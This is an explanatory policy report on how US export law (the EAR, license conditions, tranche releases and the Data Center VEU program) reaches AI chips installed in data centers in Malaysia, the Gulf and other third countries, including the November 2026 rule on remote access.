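# Controlling AI chips after export to data centers in third countries

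## What US export law still reaches once chips are installed abroad

The United States restricts the export of AI chips, the processors built for training and running AI models, and claims authority over them after they leave the country. The best-known are Nvidia's data-center GPUs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The main target of the chip restrictions is China. Their stated purpose in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is to restrict China's access to technology that could modernize its military.

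Many of these chips now run in third countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which are neither the United States nor targets of the controls. There, the company that runs the data center (the operator) has physical possession of the chips, and the host government controls the police and courts. US export rules still apply to the chips, and the United States has some ways to penalize violations.

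### One server, from designer to cloud customer

When a server with eight Nvidia chips ends up in a Malaysian data center, Nvidia has designed the chips and paid a factory, usually in Taiwan, to make them. A server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo has mounted them in a machine with memory and networking. Some end customers buy from Nvidia directly, some from the server builder, and some through distributors and resellers, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). The few major distributors, among them TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely sell to end customers themselves. They work through resellers, which are smaller firms spread across many countries.

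Suppose this server takes the longest route, in which the operator buys it from a reseller, installs it, and rents its computing power to a cloud customer over the network.

| Stage | Owner | Holder | User |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip leaves the factory | Nvidia | Factory, then a carrier | Nobody yet |
| Server assembly | Server builder | Server builder | Nobody yet |
| Resale | Distributor, then reseller | Warehouse or freight company | Nobody yet |
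| Installation | Operator, or a firm leasing to it | Operator | Operator |
| Cloud rental | Same as before | Operator | Customer, perhaps in another country |

Until chips are installed, tracking the shipment would reveal most of what matters. Tracking the hardware reveals less once the chips are rented through the cloud, because the user can change in minutes while the server's location and owner stay the same. Shipments are hard to track too, and Avellar and Grunewald think it infeasible to trace every chip's full paper trail because it runs through many intermediaries in several jurisdictions.

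### Jurisdiction over the item

Whether the EAR applies depends first on the item, not on who holds it. Part 734 of the regulations, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, defines what is "subject to the EAR" to include everything inside the United States, all US-origin items "wherever located", and several classes of foreign-made goods. The clause on US-origin items has no time limit and no exception for goods that have changed hands.

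A chip from a Taiwanese factory is not obviously of US origin, though, and this is where the foreign direct product rule comes in. A "direct product" is something made directly with a particular technology or piece of software. The version of the rule for advanced computing covers a foreign-made item if it falls into one of the listed classes, which include AI chips and the computers that contain them, and if it also meets either of these conditions:

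- It is the direct product of certain technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR, such as controlled chip-design software.
- It comes from a plant outside the United States that is the direct product of certain US-origin technology or software, or that has a "major component" of that kind. A major component is any equipment essential to production, and testing equipment counts.

So one essential machine can be enough to bring a factory's AI chips under US rules. Advanced chip factories depend heavily on US tools and software, and in practice the rule covers nearly all advanced AI chips made abroad. It applies when the maker or seller knows the item is going to "any location worldwide", so the destination hardly limits its reach. BIS kept that worldwide scope when it rewrote the chip controls in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim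 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

BIS does enforce rules of this type against foreign companies. In a June 2026 settlement recorded on BIS's *News and Updates* page, the German engineering group Bosch agreed to pay a penalty of about $36 million. Over four years, Bosch had shipped about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and automotive software to the Chinese company Huawei and its affiliates without the necessary US license. The goods were not AI chips, but BIS claimed the same kind of jurisdiction, over a foreign company's products made outside the United States.

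An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a license to be moved. Whether it needs one depends on its classification, destination, recipient and intended use. Because the EAR still applies after the first shipment, a later reexport or in-country transfer can also require a license. BIS defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in end use or end user within the same foreign country.

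A reseller in Singapore who sends the server to Malaysia is reexporting it. If the Malaysian operator later sells it to another company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer. A change in end use also counts as a transfer, even if the server stays with the same operator. Under the November 2026 rule, which relies on this point, an operator may need a license for chips it has had for years if its data center begins supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

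In its case against Cadence, a US maker of chip-design tools, BIS treated a later transfer of exported products as a separate offense. Cadence had sold tools to a Chinese customer that was an alias for a military university on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties to which exports need a license that BIS usually refuses. Cadence later froze that account and agreed to transfer the contracts, along with products it had already delivered, to another Chinese company linked to the same university. BIS counted the transfer of the previously exported software and technology as two violations, in addition to 56 for the original sales.

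License requirements can depend on who receives the chips as well as where they are shipped. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement applies wherever the company operates, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Sellers therefore need a license to supply a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia.

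The EAR also reaches some things that happen while a chip sits in its rack. Under its list of violations, BIS forbids anyone to store, use, sell or service an item knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. An operator who learns that a reseller diverted the servers it bought cannot lawfully go on running them as if nothing had happened. (Diversion means moving a chip to a place, user or use that its authorization does not allow.)

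US export law also covers software keys. A key that lets a customer use hardware, or that renews an existing license to use it, needs the same authorization as the hardware. If the operator is added to the Entity List after buying its servers, the next key can need an export license even if the original sale did not. This matters only for equipment that depends on such keys, and it does not cover keys that unlock dormant features.

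Remote use of chips was long the large gap in US export controls. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the gap to a January 2009 BIS advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia, and the rental needed no license. The November 2026 rule narrows the gap without declaring all remote access an export. In the rule, BIS also makes assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese customers remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions significant but contestable.

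### Knowledge

Several of these duties depend on what a company knew. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will arise. NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog dates this wording in the EAR to 1996. BIS infers such awareness when a company consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning them, so an exporter does not protect itself by declining to ask an obvious question.

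BIS advises exporters to look for "red flags", abnormal circumstances suggesting that an item may be going to the wrong use, user or place. For example, a newly founded reseller with no history in computing might order two hundred AI servers for delivery to a freight company's warehouse. The seller would have to find out more before shipping, even though none of this proves diversion. In the Cadence case, the evidence that the company had reason to know who its real customer was included equipment installed on the university's campus and staff shared between the university and the alias.

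The knowledge standard matters most where the sales chain is long. Avellar and Grunewald write that Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after distributors or resellers sell the chips on, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. The foreign reseller is liable, since US authorities hold that "the law follows the goods". Liability therefore tends to fall on the firm closest to the diversion, which may be a small company with nothing to lose in the United States. Each further resale makes it harder to show what the large American firms knew, though they have the most to lose.

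Some duties apply regardless of what the exporter knows. Where the EAR requires a license for a particular destination, the exporter needs one even if the intended use is innocent. Country-based requirements appeal to regulators partly because BIS does not have to prove what the seller suspected about the customer.

### Chips on another state's soil

This legal authority does not give the US equivalent practical power over an installed chip. A US inspector, for example, has no general right to enter a Malaysian data center. The regulations reflect part of this gap. US law authorizes BIS to investigate abroad, demand information, and carry out checks before licensing and after shipment, but BIS commits its officials to act with due care in a foreign jurisdiction and, as far as possible, consistently with the host government's laws.

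Under the EAR, complying with foreign law does not release a company from its US duties, or vice versa. If BIS told an operator to stop using its chips and the host government ordered it to keep them running, the operator would have to break one of the two orders, and the host government could send police to the site the same day to enforce its own.

From a distance, the United States can mostly just punish people and withhold future goods. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign company unilaterally. A criminal case requires a Justice Department indictment and, if the suspect is abroad, usually extradition, which depends on another government. Avellar and Grunewald add that tracking chips once a foreign company owns them may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it would require access to company records and perhaps on-site inspections.

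Bosch disclosed its violations voluntarily and cooperated. A multinational with customers, bank accounts and suppliers in the United States has good reasons to do that. A reseller set up for a single shipment has far fewer, and a state-backed operator may expect its own government to protect it.

The November 2026 rule adds pressure on host governments. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements for chips or a lower status in the US export control system. These threats give a country that wants more chips a real reason to prevent evasion, but they are much less effective against one that has decided it already has enough or has found another supplier.

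An installed chip can run without a valid export license as long as it has electricity, cooling and working software, so a US order has no effect on it until someone at the data center complies. BIS seems aware of what it would mean to require operators to stop. When it restated the headquarters rule in May 2026, it said that, "until further notice", bona fide data center operators acting consistently with the EAR did not have to stop using or servicing their chips on the basis of that guidance, according to Crowell & Moring.

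### Where, who and what for

To apply any of these rules to a chip in Malaysia, someone has to establish where it is, who holds or uses it, and what they use it for. Avellar and Grunewald sort methods of checking compliance in the same way, into end-location, end-user and end-use verification. Moving the chip to another country can be an illegal reexport, transferring it to another holder can be an illegal in-country transfer, and using it for a different purpose can require a license even if the same company keeps it.

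A chip's location, owner and user are largely independent of one another. Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia without the required licenses. In that situation, every chip could be at its declared location, and a perfect location check would find nothing wrong. A Malaysian-owned data center that rented its machines to a Chinese developer would pass both a location check and an ownership check. Only its customer records, or some information about what the chips were computing, would reveal the arrangement.

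Location is also the easiest of the three to establish. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections and signal-delay measurements as highly effective and checks on customers' identity as medium. Of the two methods they consider for end use, they rate one low and the other medium. These ratings are judgments rather than test results, but the order is plausible because an outsider can measure a chip's position, while owners can hide behind shell companies and the purpose of a computation is visible mainly to the people running it.

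### Timeline

Recent US documents use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence" or "AI". BIS cites Executive Order 14434 for the change, and the 2025 press releases now on its website also use the new term. The term refers to the same chips and does not mean AI that surpasses humans.

The first broad controls on AI chips for China date from October 7, 2022, and BIS widened them with a rule effective November 17, 2023. On September 30, 2024, BIS created a program to approve trusted foreign data centers in advance, described in its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have introduced tiered licensing worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In July 2026, BIS allowed the UAE government and certain companies to receive advanced chips in the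 UAE without a license. The rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19, 2026, also formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

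## Setting license conditions before shipment

The United States has the most influence over a chip before it ships, because BIS can refuse the license. BIS can also grant the license with conditions, which are duties that continue after shipment, such as filing reports, keeping certain people away from the chips or letting US officials inspect them. Breaking a condition violates the EAR even if no chip reaches China.

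### From application to license

Suppose a server builder wants to ship 2,000 servers containing 16,000 chips to a data center in Malaysia. Its application describes the items, the parties and the intended use. Under BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, officials then review every party's reliability and any available intelligence. Within nine days, BIS decides the case itself, returns it or refers it to other agencies, chiefly the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Those agencies have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and BIS treats an agency that misses the deadline as having no objection. Disagreements go to an interagency committee, then to two higher boards and, if an agency still dissents, to the President. The process should take at most 90 days.

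Several steps can pause the time limit for processing a license application. US officials may carry out a pre-license check to confirm that the buyer is real and reliable, and BIS takes it into account if the buyer or the host government prevents the check. The State Department may ask the host government for assurances about how the buyer will use the chips. BIS may also tell the applicant that it intends to deny the license and name changes that would make it reconsider, and the time limit can be paused while the applicant gets the foreign parties to agree to them. Conditions can therefore be negotiated, and accepted by the buyer, before BIS issues the license.

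The license covers only the items, uses and parties in the application. If the server builder did not ask for permission for its customer to resell the servers, or for nationals of an embargoed country to have access, the license does not authorize either. Until 2014, BIS also wrote many standard restrictions into each license. BIS's *Standard License Condition FAQs* (2014) explain that it dropped most of them because the regulations already imposed them. So a license with few written conditions can still be strict. Officials tend to add more conditions when an application is vague, because they then have to set the limits themselves.

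BIS can revoke any license without notice, and a license obtained with a false statement is void from the day BIS issued it. Revoking or voiding a license stops further shipments under it but does not bring back the servers already in Malaysia.

The operator in Malaysia may never have dealt with BIS, so BIS's *Issuance of licenses* makes the applicant responsible for telling the other parties, including end users, in writing what the license covers and which conditions apply to them. If the license requires it, the applicant must also get a written acknowledgment back. The acknowledgment is useful evidence if an operator later claims that it did not know the terms.

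After a license expires, the exporter can ship nothing more under it, but chips already shipped remain subject to the EAR and may have years of use left. Contracts expire too, and BIS has told exporters who pass conditions on through a sales contract to state in it that the conditions continue after the contract ends. How long a duty to report or admit inspectors lasts depends heavily on its wording. A duty that lasts "for as long as the operator holds the chips" is much safer than one with a fixed term that might end before the hardware wears out.

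### The main types of condition

BIS rarely publishes the terms of individual chip licenses, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out criteria for some sales to China itself, which suggest what it can ask for. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples. BIS also considers the chips' physical security and how the recipient screens customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

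For a data center in a third country, the main options are these:

| Condition | Evidence of a breach | Who would see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips stay at a named site | Chips missing from their racks, or responding from elsewhere | Site staff, inspectors, whoever runs a remote location check |
| Inventory records | Serial numbers that do not match the shipping list | The operator, and BIS if it has both lists |
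| Periodic reports | A missing report, or figures that contradict other records | BIS |
| Physical and network security | Unexplained entries in door logs, unknown administrator accounts | The operator, an outside auditor |
| Barred customers and staff | Contracts, payments, ownership and personnel files | The operator, sometimes a bank or the host government |
| Consent to inspection | A refused or delayed visit | BIS, at once |
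| Limits on resale | Invoices, customs entries, a repair request from an unknown company | The new buyer, customs officers, the chip maker |
| Release in tranches | Shipments above the approved amount | The exporter, BIS, US customs |

The operator appears in many of these rows and is the party with a reason to hide a breach, so records from someone else are valuable. For example, a site condition is weak without serial numbers, because an operator that had sold 800 of its 16,000 chips could borrow 800 of the same model for the day of the inspection. If the exporter gave BIS the serial numbers at shipment, the borrowed chips would not match.

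Periodic reports have a similar weakness. BIS notices immediately if a report doesn't arrive, but a false report looks like a true one until someone compares it with another source. Security logs are better evidence if the operator has to send copies to an outside auditor as it creates them, because it can't secretly edit them later.

Conditions on customers and staff are hard to check. A badge log shows who entered the building, but an administrator can control servers from another country, and a barred customer can rent them through a shell company. A condition requiring the operator to accept inspections is valuable because the operator can hardly conceal a refusal. However, the operator's consent does not commit the host government to let US officials in.

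Resale can go unnoticed if the host government keeps poor records. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) quotes a Malaysian minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, as saying on December 1 that the authorities were struggling to enforce the new US rules because they lacked proper records of chip customers in the country. Malaysian officials had to ask Washington who the first buyers were, so for now a license cannot count on them to notice a resale.

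### The licenses for Microsoft, G42 and Humain

The Gulf licenses are among the best-documented examples, though most of their terms are secret. Microsoft received the earliest of these licenses. It runs its own data centers in the UAE and has invested $1.5 billion in G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company. G42 and Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, received their own approvals in November 2025.

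| Recipient | Approved by | Quantity | Official description of the conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, UAE | Biden administration | Equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s accumulated | Strong cybersecurity, national security and other technology conditions |
| Microsoft, UAE | Trump administration, September 2025 | Equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, as GB300s | "Updated and stringent technology safeguards" |
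| G42, UAE | Trump administration, November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | "Rigorous security and reporting requirements" |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Trump administration, November 2025 | Equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s | The same |

Microsoft's figures come from its own blog post, and those for G42 and Humain come from the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Microsoft counts in equivalents of the A100, a chip from 2020, while the Commerce Department uses equivalents of the GB300, which belongs to Nvidia's far more powerful Blackwell generation. Microsoft's 60,400 A100 equivalents are therefore many fewer than 60,400 physical chips and much less computing power than G42's 35,000 GB300 equivalents. Because Microsoft gives no conversion rate, an outsider cannot work out how many devices an inspector should expect to find, although BIS presumably can.

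Microsoft also had to keep personnel from Country Group D:5 or on the Entity List out of the facility, according to two people familiar with the deal cited in Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024). Microsoft declined to comment on the report, according to a Reuters story in The Edge Malaysia. If the account is right, the condition partly repeats the default rule that nationals of embargoed countries have no access unless the applicant asks for it. Writing it down still helps, because Microsoft then has a specific duty to keep these people out and an auditor knows which files to check.

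Microsoft also has a binding assurance agreement with G42 that covers security, export controls and customer checks. The two companies drew it up in consultation with both governments. The agreement is separate from the export licenses but addresses many of the same risks.

The Commerce Department has not published detailed conditions for the G42 and Humain approvals. When it announced them, it said that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. This suggests that some details were still unsettled after the department had announced the quantities. The public does not know which sites the approvals cover, how often the companies must report, whom they must bar, whether US officials may inspect without notice, or how long the duties last. The department also has not said whether it will release the chips in stages. The Middle East Institute's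 *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the government to publish the requirements as part of a clear roadmap for Gulf exports.

Some of this should arguably stay secret, because a published list of guard routines or network defenses would help an intruder. Reporting intervals and the existence of an inspection right are less sensitive, and without knowing them, nobody outside the government and the companies can judge whether "rigorous" is accurate.

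The United States can also enforce license conditions more easily against Microsoft than against G42. Microsoft is an American company that operates the chips itself, so BIS can pursue the same company that is bound by the conditions and controls the chips. G42 is a foreign company that receives chips from an exporter, which has to pass the conditions on to it. Most of G42's business and assets are also outside the United States, so its desire for more American chips is probably a stronger reason to comply than the threat of a fine.

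### The five-country license requirement

When BIS approved these shipments, sales to the Gulf already needed licenses, but sales to Malaysia or Singapore generally did not unless the buyer had a parent company in China or another embargoed country. BIS therefore had no routine opportunity to attach conditions to chips going to some of the busiest data center markets in Asia. Under the November 2026 rule, sellers now need a license to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

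BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" for all five countries, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. According to the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the rule, which is unusual for export controls.

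Malaysia shows why officials were worried. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called the country a "high-risk transshipment point" for smuggled chips, though he credited its officials with beginning to crack down. He recommended helping Malaysia find out who really owned its many new data center companies. Smuggling is easier in a large legitimate market, where an order for a few thousand chips attracts little attention. But the requirement covers every buyer in the five countries that does not qualify for an exclusion, including those with no record of diversion.

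The main exclusion is for companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies when such a company is the final recipient or end user, and whoever exports, reexports or transfers the items must report the transaction. If Microsoft orders servers for a site in Malaysia, the seller can ship them without a license but must file a report. If a Malaysian company orders the same servers for a neighboring site, the seller needs a license, and BIS can attach any of the conditions above.

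The exclusion makes sense if the main worry is that a buyer will vanish or ignore a US order, because an American parent company has assets and executives within reach of US courts. US ownership offers less protection against theft by local staff or seizure by the host government, since the chips are in the same country whoever owns them. BIS learns from the report that a shipment took place and who received it, but the exclusion by itself does not impose the site inspections or access limits that BIS could write into a license.

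The new requirement has a limited effect on chips already in the five countries because it applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. A Malaysian operator with 5,000 chips does not need a license under the requirement to keep running them as before. Its supplier does need one to send 1,000 more, and the operator may need one to sell its old chips to another Malaysian company. Chips in transit when the rule took effect may qualify for a 30-day grace period.

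The rule sets a 90-day period for data centers that were already supplying large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other embargoed countries. These data centers fall under the rule's separate control on remote access. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported instead that companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to obtain the new licenses.

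BIS could still use the five-country requirement to learn about older chips. When an operator wants more chips, BIS could grant the license only if the operator provides a full inventory of the chips it already has, including those that arrived before November 2026. An operator with no plans to expand would have little reason to cooperate.

### Releasing chips in tranches

A tranche is one part of an order that BIS releases separately. Instead of licensing 40,000 chips at once, BIS might license 10,000, check what happened to them, and then decide on the next 10,000. The argument is that a buyer has the most to lose from a breach while it is still waiting for chips.

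The following numbers are an illustration and do not describe any real license. An operator wants 40,000 chips in four equal tranches. It expects to earn $5,000 in profit from lawful use of each chip. A barred Chinese customer offers an extra $2,000 for every chip already installed. If BIS discovers the breach in time, it cancels all remaining tranches. Leaving fines aside, the operator gains by cheating when

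installed chips × $2,000 > chance of discovery × chips still to come × $5,000.

| Tranches delivered | Gain from cheating | Expected loss if discovery is certain | Expected loss if the chance is 50% | Expected loss if the chance is 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $20 million | $150 million | $75 million | $30 million |
| 2 | $40 million | $100 million | $50 million | $20 million |
| 3 | $60 million | $50 million | $25 million | $10 million |
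| 4 | $80 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Cheating is not worthwhile until the third tranche has arrived if discovery is certain, but it is already worthwhile after the second if the chance of discovery is 20%. How well tranches deter cheating therefore depends on the checks between them. If BIS approves the next shipment before it has the results of the last inspection, splitting the order achieves very little.

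The last row is the most troubling because, after the final delivery, the operator has all the chips and nothing more to lose in this calculation. A patient operator could comply with the license conditions until then. Smaller tranches do not solve this, since every order has a last delivery. The problem is smaller if the buyer keeps wanting more chips, as AI companies often do because each new generation makes the old one less competitive.

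Humain still has a lot to lose. It announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips on the day the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000, according to a Reuters report carried by KFGO. If the two figures count chips in roughly the same way, the approval covered about 6% of the planned purchase.

The UAE approvals also came in stages, though nobody has published a formal schedule for them. The first licenses under a May 2025 US-UAE agreement went to American customers such as Oracle for projects in the UAE. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) described them as an initial step. In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), a Microsoft executive predicted that meeting the security requirements would open the way for other American companies and possibly G42. ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion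 in UAE*, published while G42 was still waiting for direct access, quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that G42 had made "enormous progress" on the systems it needed to comply with US law.

This is weak evidence that buyers make an effort while they wait for approval. Smith received a seat on G42's board as part of Microsoft's investment, so he is not a neutral judge of its progress. Diplomacy may also explain the timing, since the approvals for G42 and Humain coincided with the Saudi crown prince's visit to the United States.

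The US government also has to be willing to stop the next shipment. Reuters valued 35,000 Blackwell chips at about $1 billion, so canceling a shipment of that size would cost American suppliers a great deal and might damage relations with the host government. A buyer that expects Washington to back down will take the threat less seriously, much as it would if violations were less likely to be discovered. BIS has since given up much of this leverage over the UAE. In July, BIS (2026) introduced license-free access for the UAE government and approved companies there, so it no longer has to decide on each of their new orders.

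## Approving a data center operator in advance

BIS can also examine a buyer once, in depth, and then let it order chips without a new decision for each order. In September 2024 it created the Data Center Validated End User (Data Center VEU) authorization to do this for data centers. A validated end user is a company that BIS has vetted and named on a public list. Since 2007, BIS has run a similar program, now called General VEU, for factories, laboratories and equipment depots in China and India.

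### Who can apply and what approval allows

Under BIS's Authorization Validated End-User (VEU) program, an operator can qualify in any country where advanced AI chips need a US license, except those in Country Group D:5. In 2024, eligible countries included Saudi Arabia and the UAE but not Malaysia or Singapore. Because eligibility depends on the license requirement, not on a fixed list of countries, the November 2026 license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries should have made all five eligible, if the program is still open.

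The operator or one of its suppliers can apply to the End-User Review Committee, which the Commerce Department chairs. BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) lists the other members as the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, and other agencies where appropriate. The committee can remove a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to approve one, so a single agency has more power to block an approval than it does to block an ordinary license.

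The committee considers the operator's compliance record, its technology plans, its ties to US and foreign companies, and whether it can prevent misuse of its computing power. It can ask for a site visit before deciding. It also looks at the host country's own export controls and at whether the host government has given assurances about safe and secure use. An operator that is refused can still apply for ordinary licenses, and the refusal creates no new license requirement.

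If the committee agrees, BIS sends a letter setting out which items the operator may receive and on what conditions, and adds the operator's name and sites to the list in the regulations. Any exporter can then ship those items to those sites. The operator can move chips between its own approved sites in the same country, but it needs separate permission to send them abroad and cannot use the program to transfer them to another company.

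General VEU lets a company use equipment in a building it does not own if it can show effective control over the building. The data center version refers only to the operator's "own facility". Many cloud companies rent space in other companies' buildings, so they might not qualify under a strict reading.

The sample conditions BIS published in 2024 include a promise not to supply computing power above certain thresholds to companies or countries of concern. BIS could therefore have restricted remote use at an approved data center two years before it wrote its general rule on remote use.

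### The application

The 2024 application covers far more than an order for chips:

| Subject | What the operator submits |
| --- | --- |
| Ownership | Corporate structure, subsidiaries and joint ventures; ties to governments and militaries; dealings with companies on the Entity List or the Military End-User List |
| Sites | The street address of every location where it will use the chips |
| Chips | The type, performance and intended use of each item, and why the data center needs it |
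| Customers | Current and potential customers, unless a law or a similarly exceptional obstacle prevents disclosure |
| Physical security | Guards, monitoring and entry rules for each site |
| Network security | Network design, service providers, activity logs, cloud settings, a system for identifying cloud customers, and plans for handling incidents |
| Suppliers | A plan to keep Chinese equipment and vendors out |
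| Staff | A personnel security plan, rules on who may enter or log in, and training in export controls |
| Undertaking | A signed promise to follow the program's rules, keep records and admit US officials for on-site reviews |

The customer list is probably the most useful part and also the first to go out of date. A company that is still building its data center may have only a few signed contracts and a list of prospective customers. The committee can learn more by comparing the list with the operator's technology control plan, which has to explain how much computing power each use requires. If the named customers need about 5,000 chips and the operator wants 20,000, the committee can ask who the other 15,000 are for.

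BIS asks for a personnel security plan but sets no minimum standard for background checks, so the committee has to judge whether an operator's plan is good enough. In 2024, BIS also asked for a supplier plan that would keep all equipment of Chinese origin out of the data center. This was hard to meet because, read literally, it covered even cables and fans. In January 2025, BIS changed the requirement to limiting specified kinds of Chinese equipment.

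Someone with authority to bind the company must sign the undertaking. The signatory acknowledges that the chips remain subject to the EAR and agrees to the reviews. BIS then has a commitment directly from the operator and does not have to rely on the exporter to pass the terms on.

### Duties after approval

Before the first shipment, each supplier must get a certification from the operator about how it will use the items. Suppliers must also tell the operator in writing which items they are shipping under the authorization, so the operator knows which of its chips the program covers.

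The operator then reports to BIS twice a year, by July 15 for the first half of the year and by January 15 for the second. Each report describes the current inventory, when items arrived and who received them, how the computing power is being used, and who the current customers are and how much they use. Companies that reexport chips to the operator, such as a reseller in Singapore, file their own reports with quantities and values, which BIS can compare with the operator's reports. If three resellers report sending 12,000 chips in total and the operator's inventory shows 11,200, BIS can ask about the other 800.

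Customers are harder to check this way because no supplier has a matching record of them. Reporting also lags. A customer that starts renting on January 10 need not appear in a report until July 15, and if it leaves on June 20, the operator might omit it from the list of "current" customers altogether. To catch the omission, a reviewer would have to notice that the usage figures did not add up.

Between reports, the operator must promptly tell BIS about any material change, because BIS treats everything in the application as a continuing statement of fact. The sale of a large stake to a Chinese investor would clearly count. The operator's duty is less clear when the parent company of one of its smaller customers gets a new owner, and the operator makes the first judgment itself. BIS can request the underlying records at any time and review them on site.

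BIS can revise, suspend or revoke an authorization "entirely or in part", for instance by removing one site or one type of chip. The regulation does not limit the grounds to a fixed list. Obvious grounds would be false statements, refused reviews and broken conditions, but BIS does not have to prove a violation. It can also act because its policy has changed.

The VEU conditions attached to chips also end automatically if the chips stop needing a license for the country where they are located, or become eligible for a license exception. The operator must then follow the ordinary EAR rules or the terms of the exception instead. If an Emirati operator had held VEU status in July 2026, when BIS opened license-free access for approved companies in the UAE, much of its reporting duty could have ended that day. BIS would still have had the right to review records of the earlier shipments.

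### The universal and national versions

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 (BIS, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025) would have split the program into a universal VEU status, for companies based in the United States or a group of close allies, and a national VEU status, for companies based elsewhere outside the embargoed countries. Universal VEUs could have built data centers in most of the world with one approval, while national VEUs would have needed approval for each country.

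| | Universal VEU | National VEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headquarters | United States or a close ally | Most other countries, excluding China and other embargoed countries |
| Reach of one approval | Many countries | One country |
| Cap | At most 25% of the company's AI computing power outside the United States and close allies, and at most 7% in any one of those other countries | About 320,000 advanced GPUs per company and country by the end of 2027 |
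| Extra limit | US companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States | None of this kind |

An American cloud company with a million identical chips could have placed up to 250,000 of them outside the United States and its close allies, but no more than 70,000 in a single country such as the UAE.

The percentage caps limited how much computing power could be lost in any one country. Vetting cannot remove this risk, because even an honest, secure operator may put a large share of the world's computing power within reach of one foreign government, whose policy can change after the chips arrive.

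BIS also required more from national applicants. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748*, as amended by the Diffusion Rule, only national applicants had to list their customers. They also had to explain how they would verify that chips had not left the approved country, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers and return. Both kinds of applicant needed a track record or a credible plan for meeting security standards and US export law, and *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* added respect for human rights.

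The lighter treatment of universal applicants is hard to justify as a way of catching diversion, because an American company can rent chips to a front company by mistake as easily as an Emirati one can, and its chips can also be stolen. The lighter treatment makes more sense as a bet that US authorities could find out about diversion and impose penalties afterwards.

BIS never enforced these requirements. Most of the rule's duties were to begin on May 15, 2025, according to the congressional watchdog GAO, but the Commerce Department announced on May 13 that it would rescind the rule. The text, including the instructions for applicants, was still in the regulations in early 2026. The requirement to explain location checks was still there in June 2026, and the vetting guidelines were still there in August. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance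 in the meantime.

In November 2026, BIS formally rescinded the changes made by the Diffusion Rule, including the universal and national versions and their caps. The 2024 program predates the Diffusion Rule, so by BIS's description it should have survived in its original form. But *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter article, lists the whole Data Center VEU framework among the deleted provisions, though elsewhere it mentions only the caps. BIS's description is better evidence of what it intended, but an operator would still be wise to ask BIS whether it is accepting applications before writing one.

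### No known approvals

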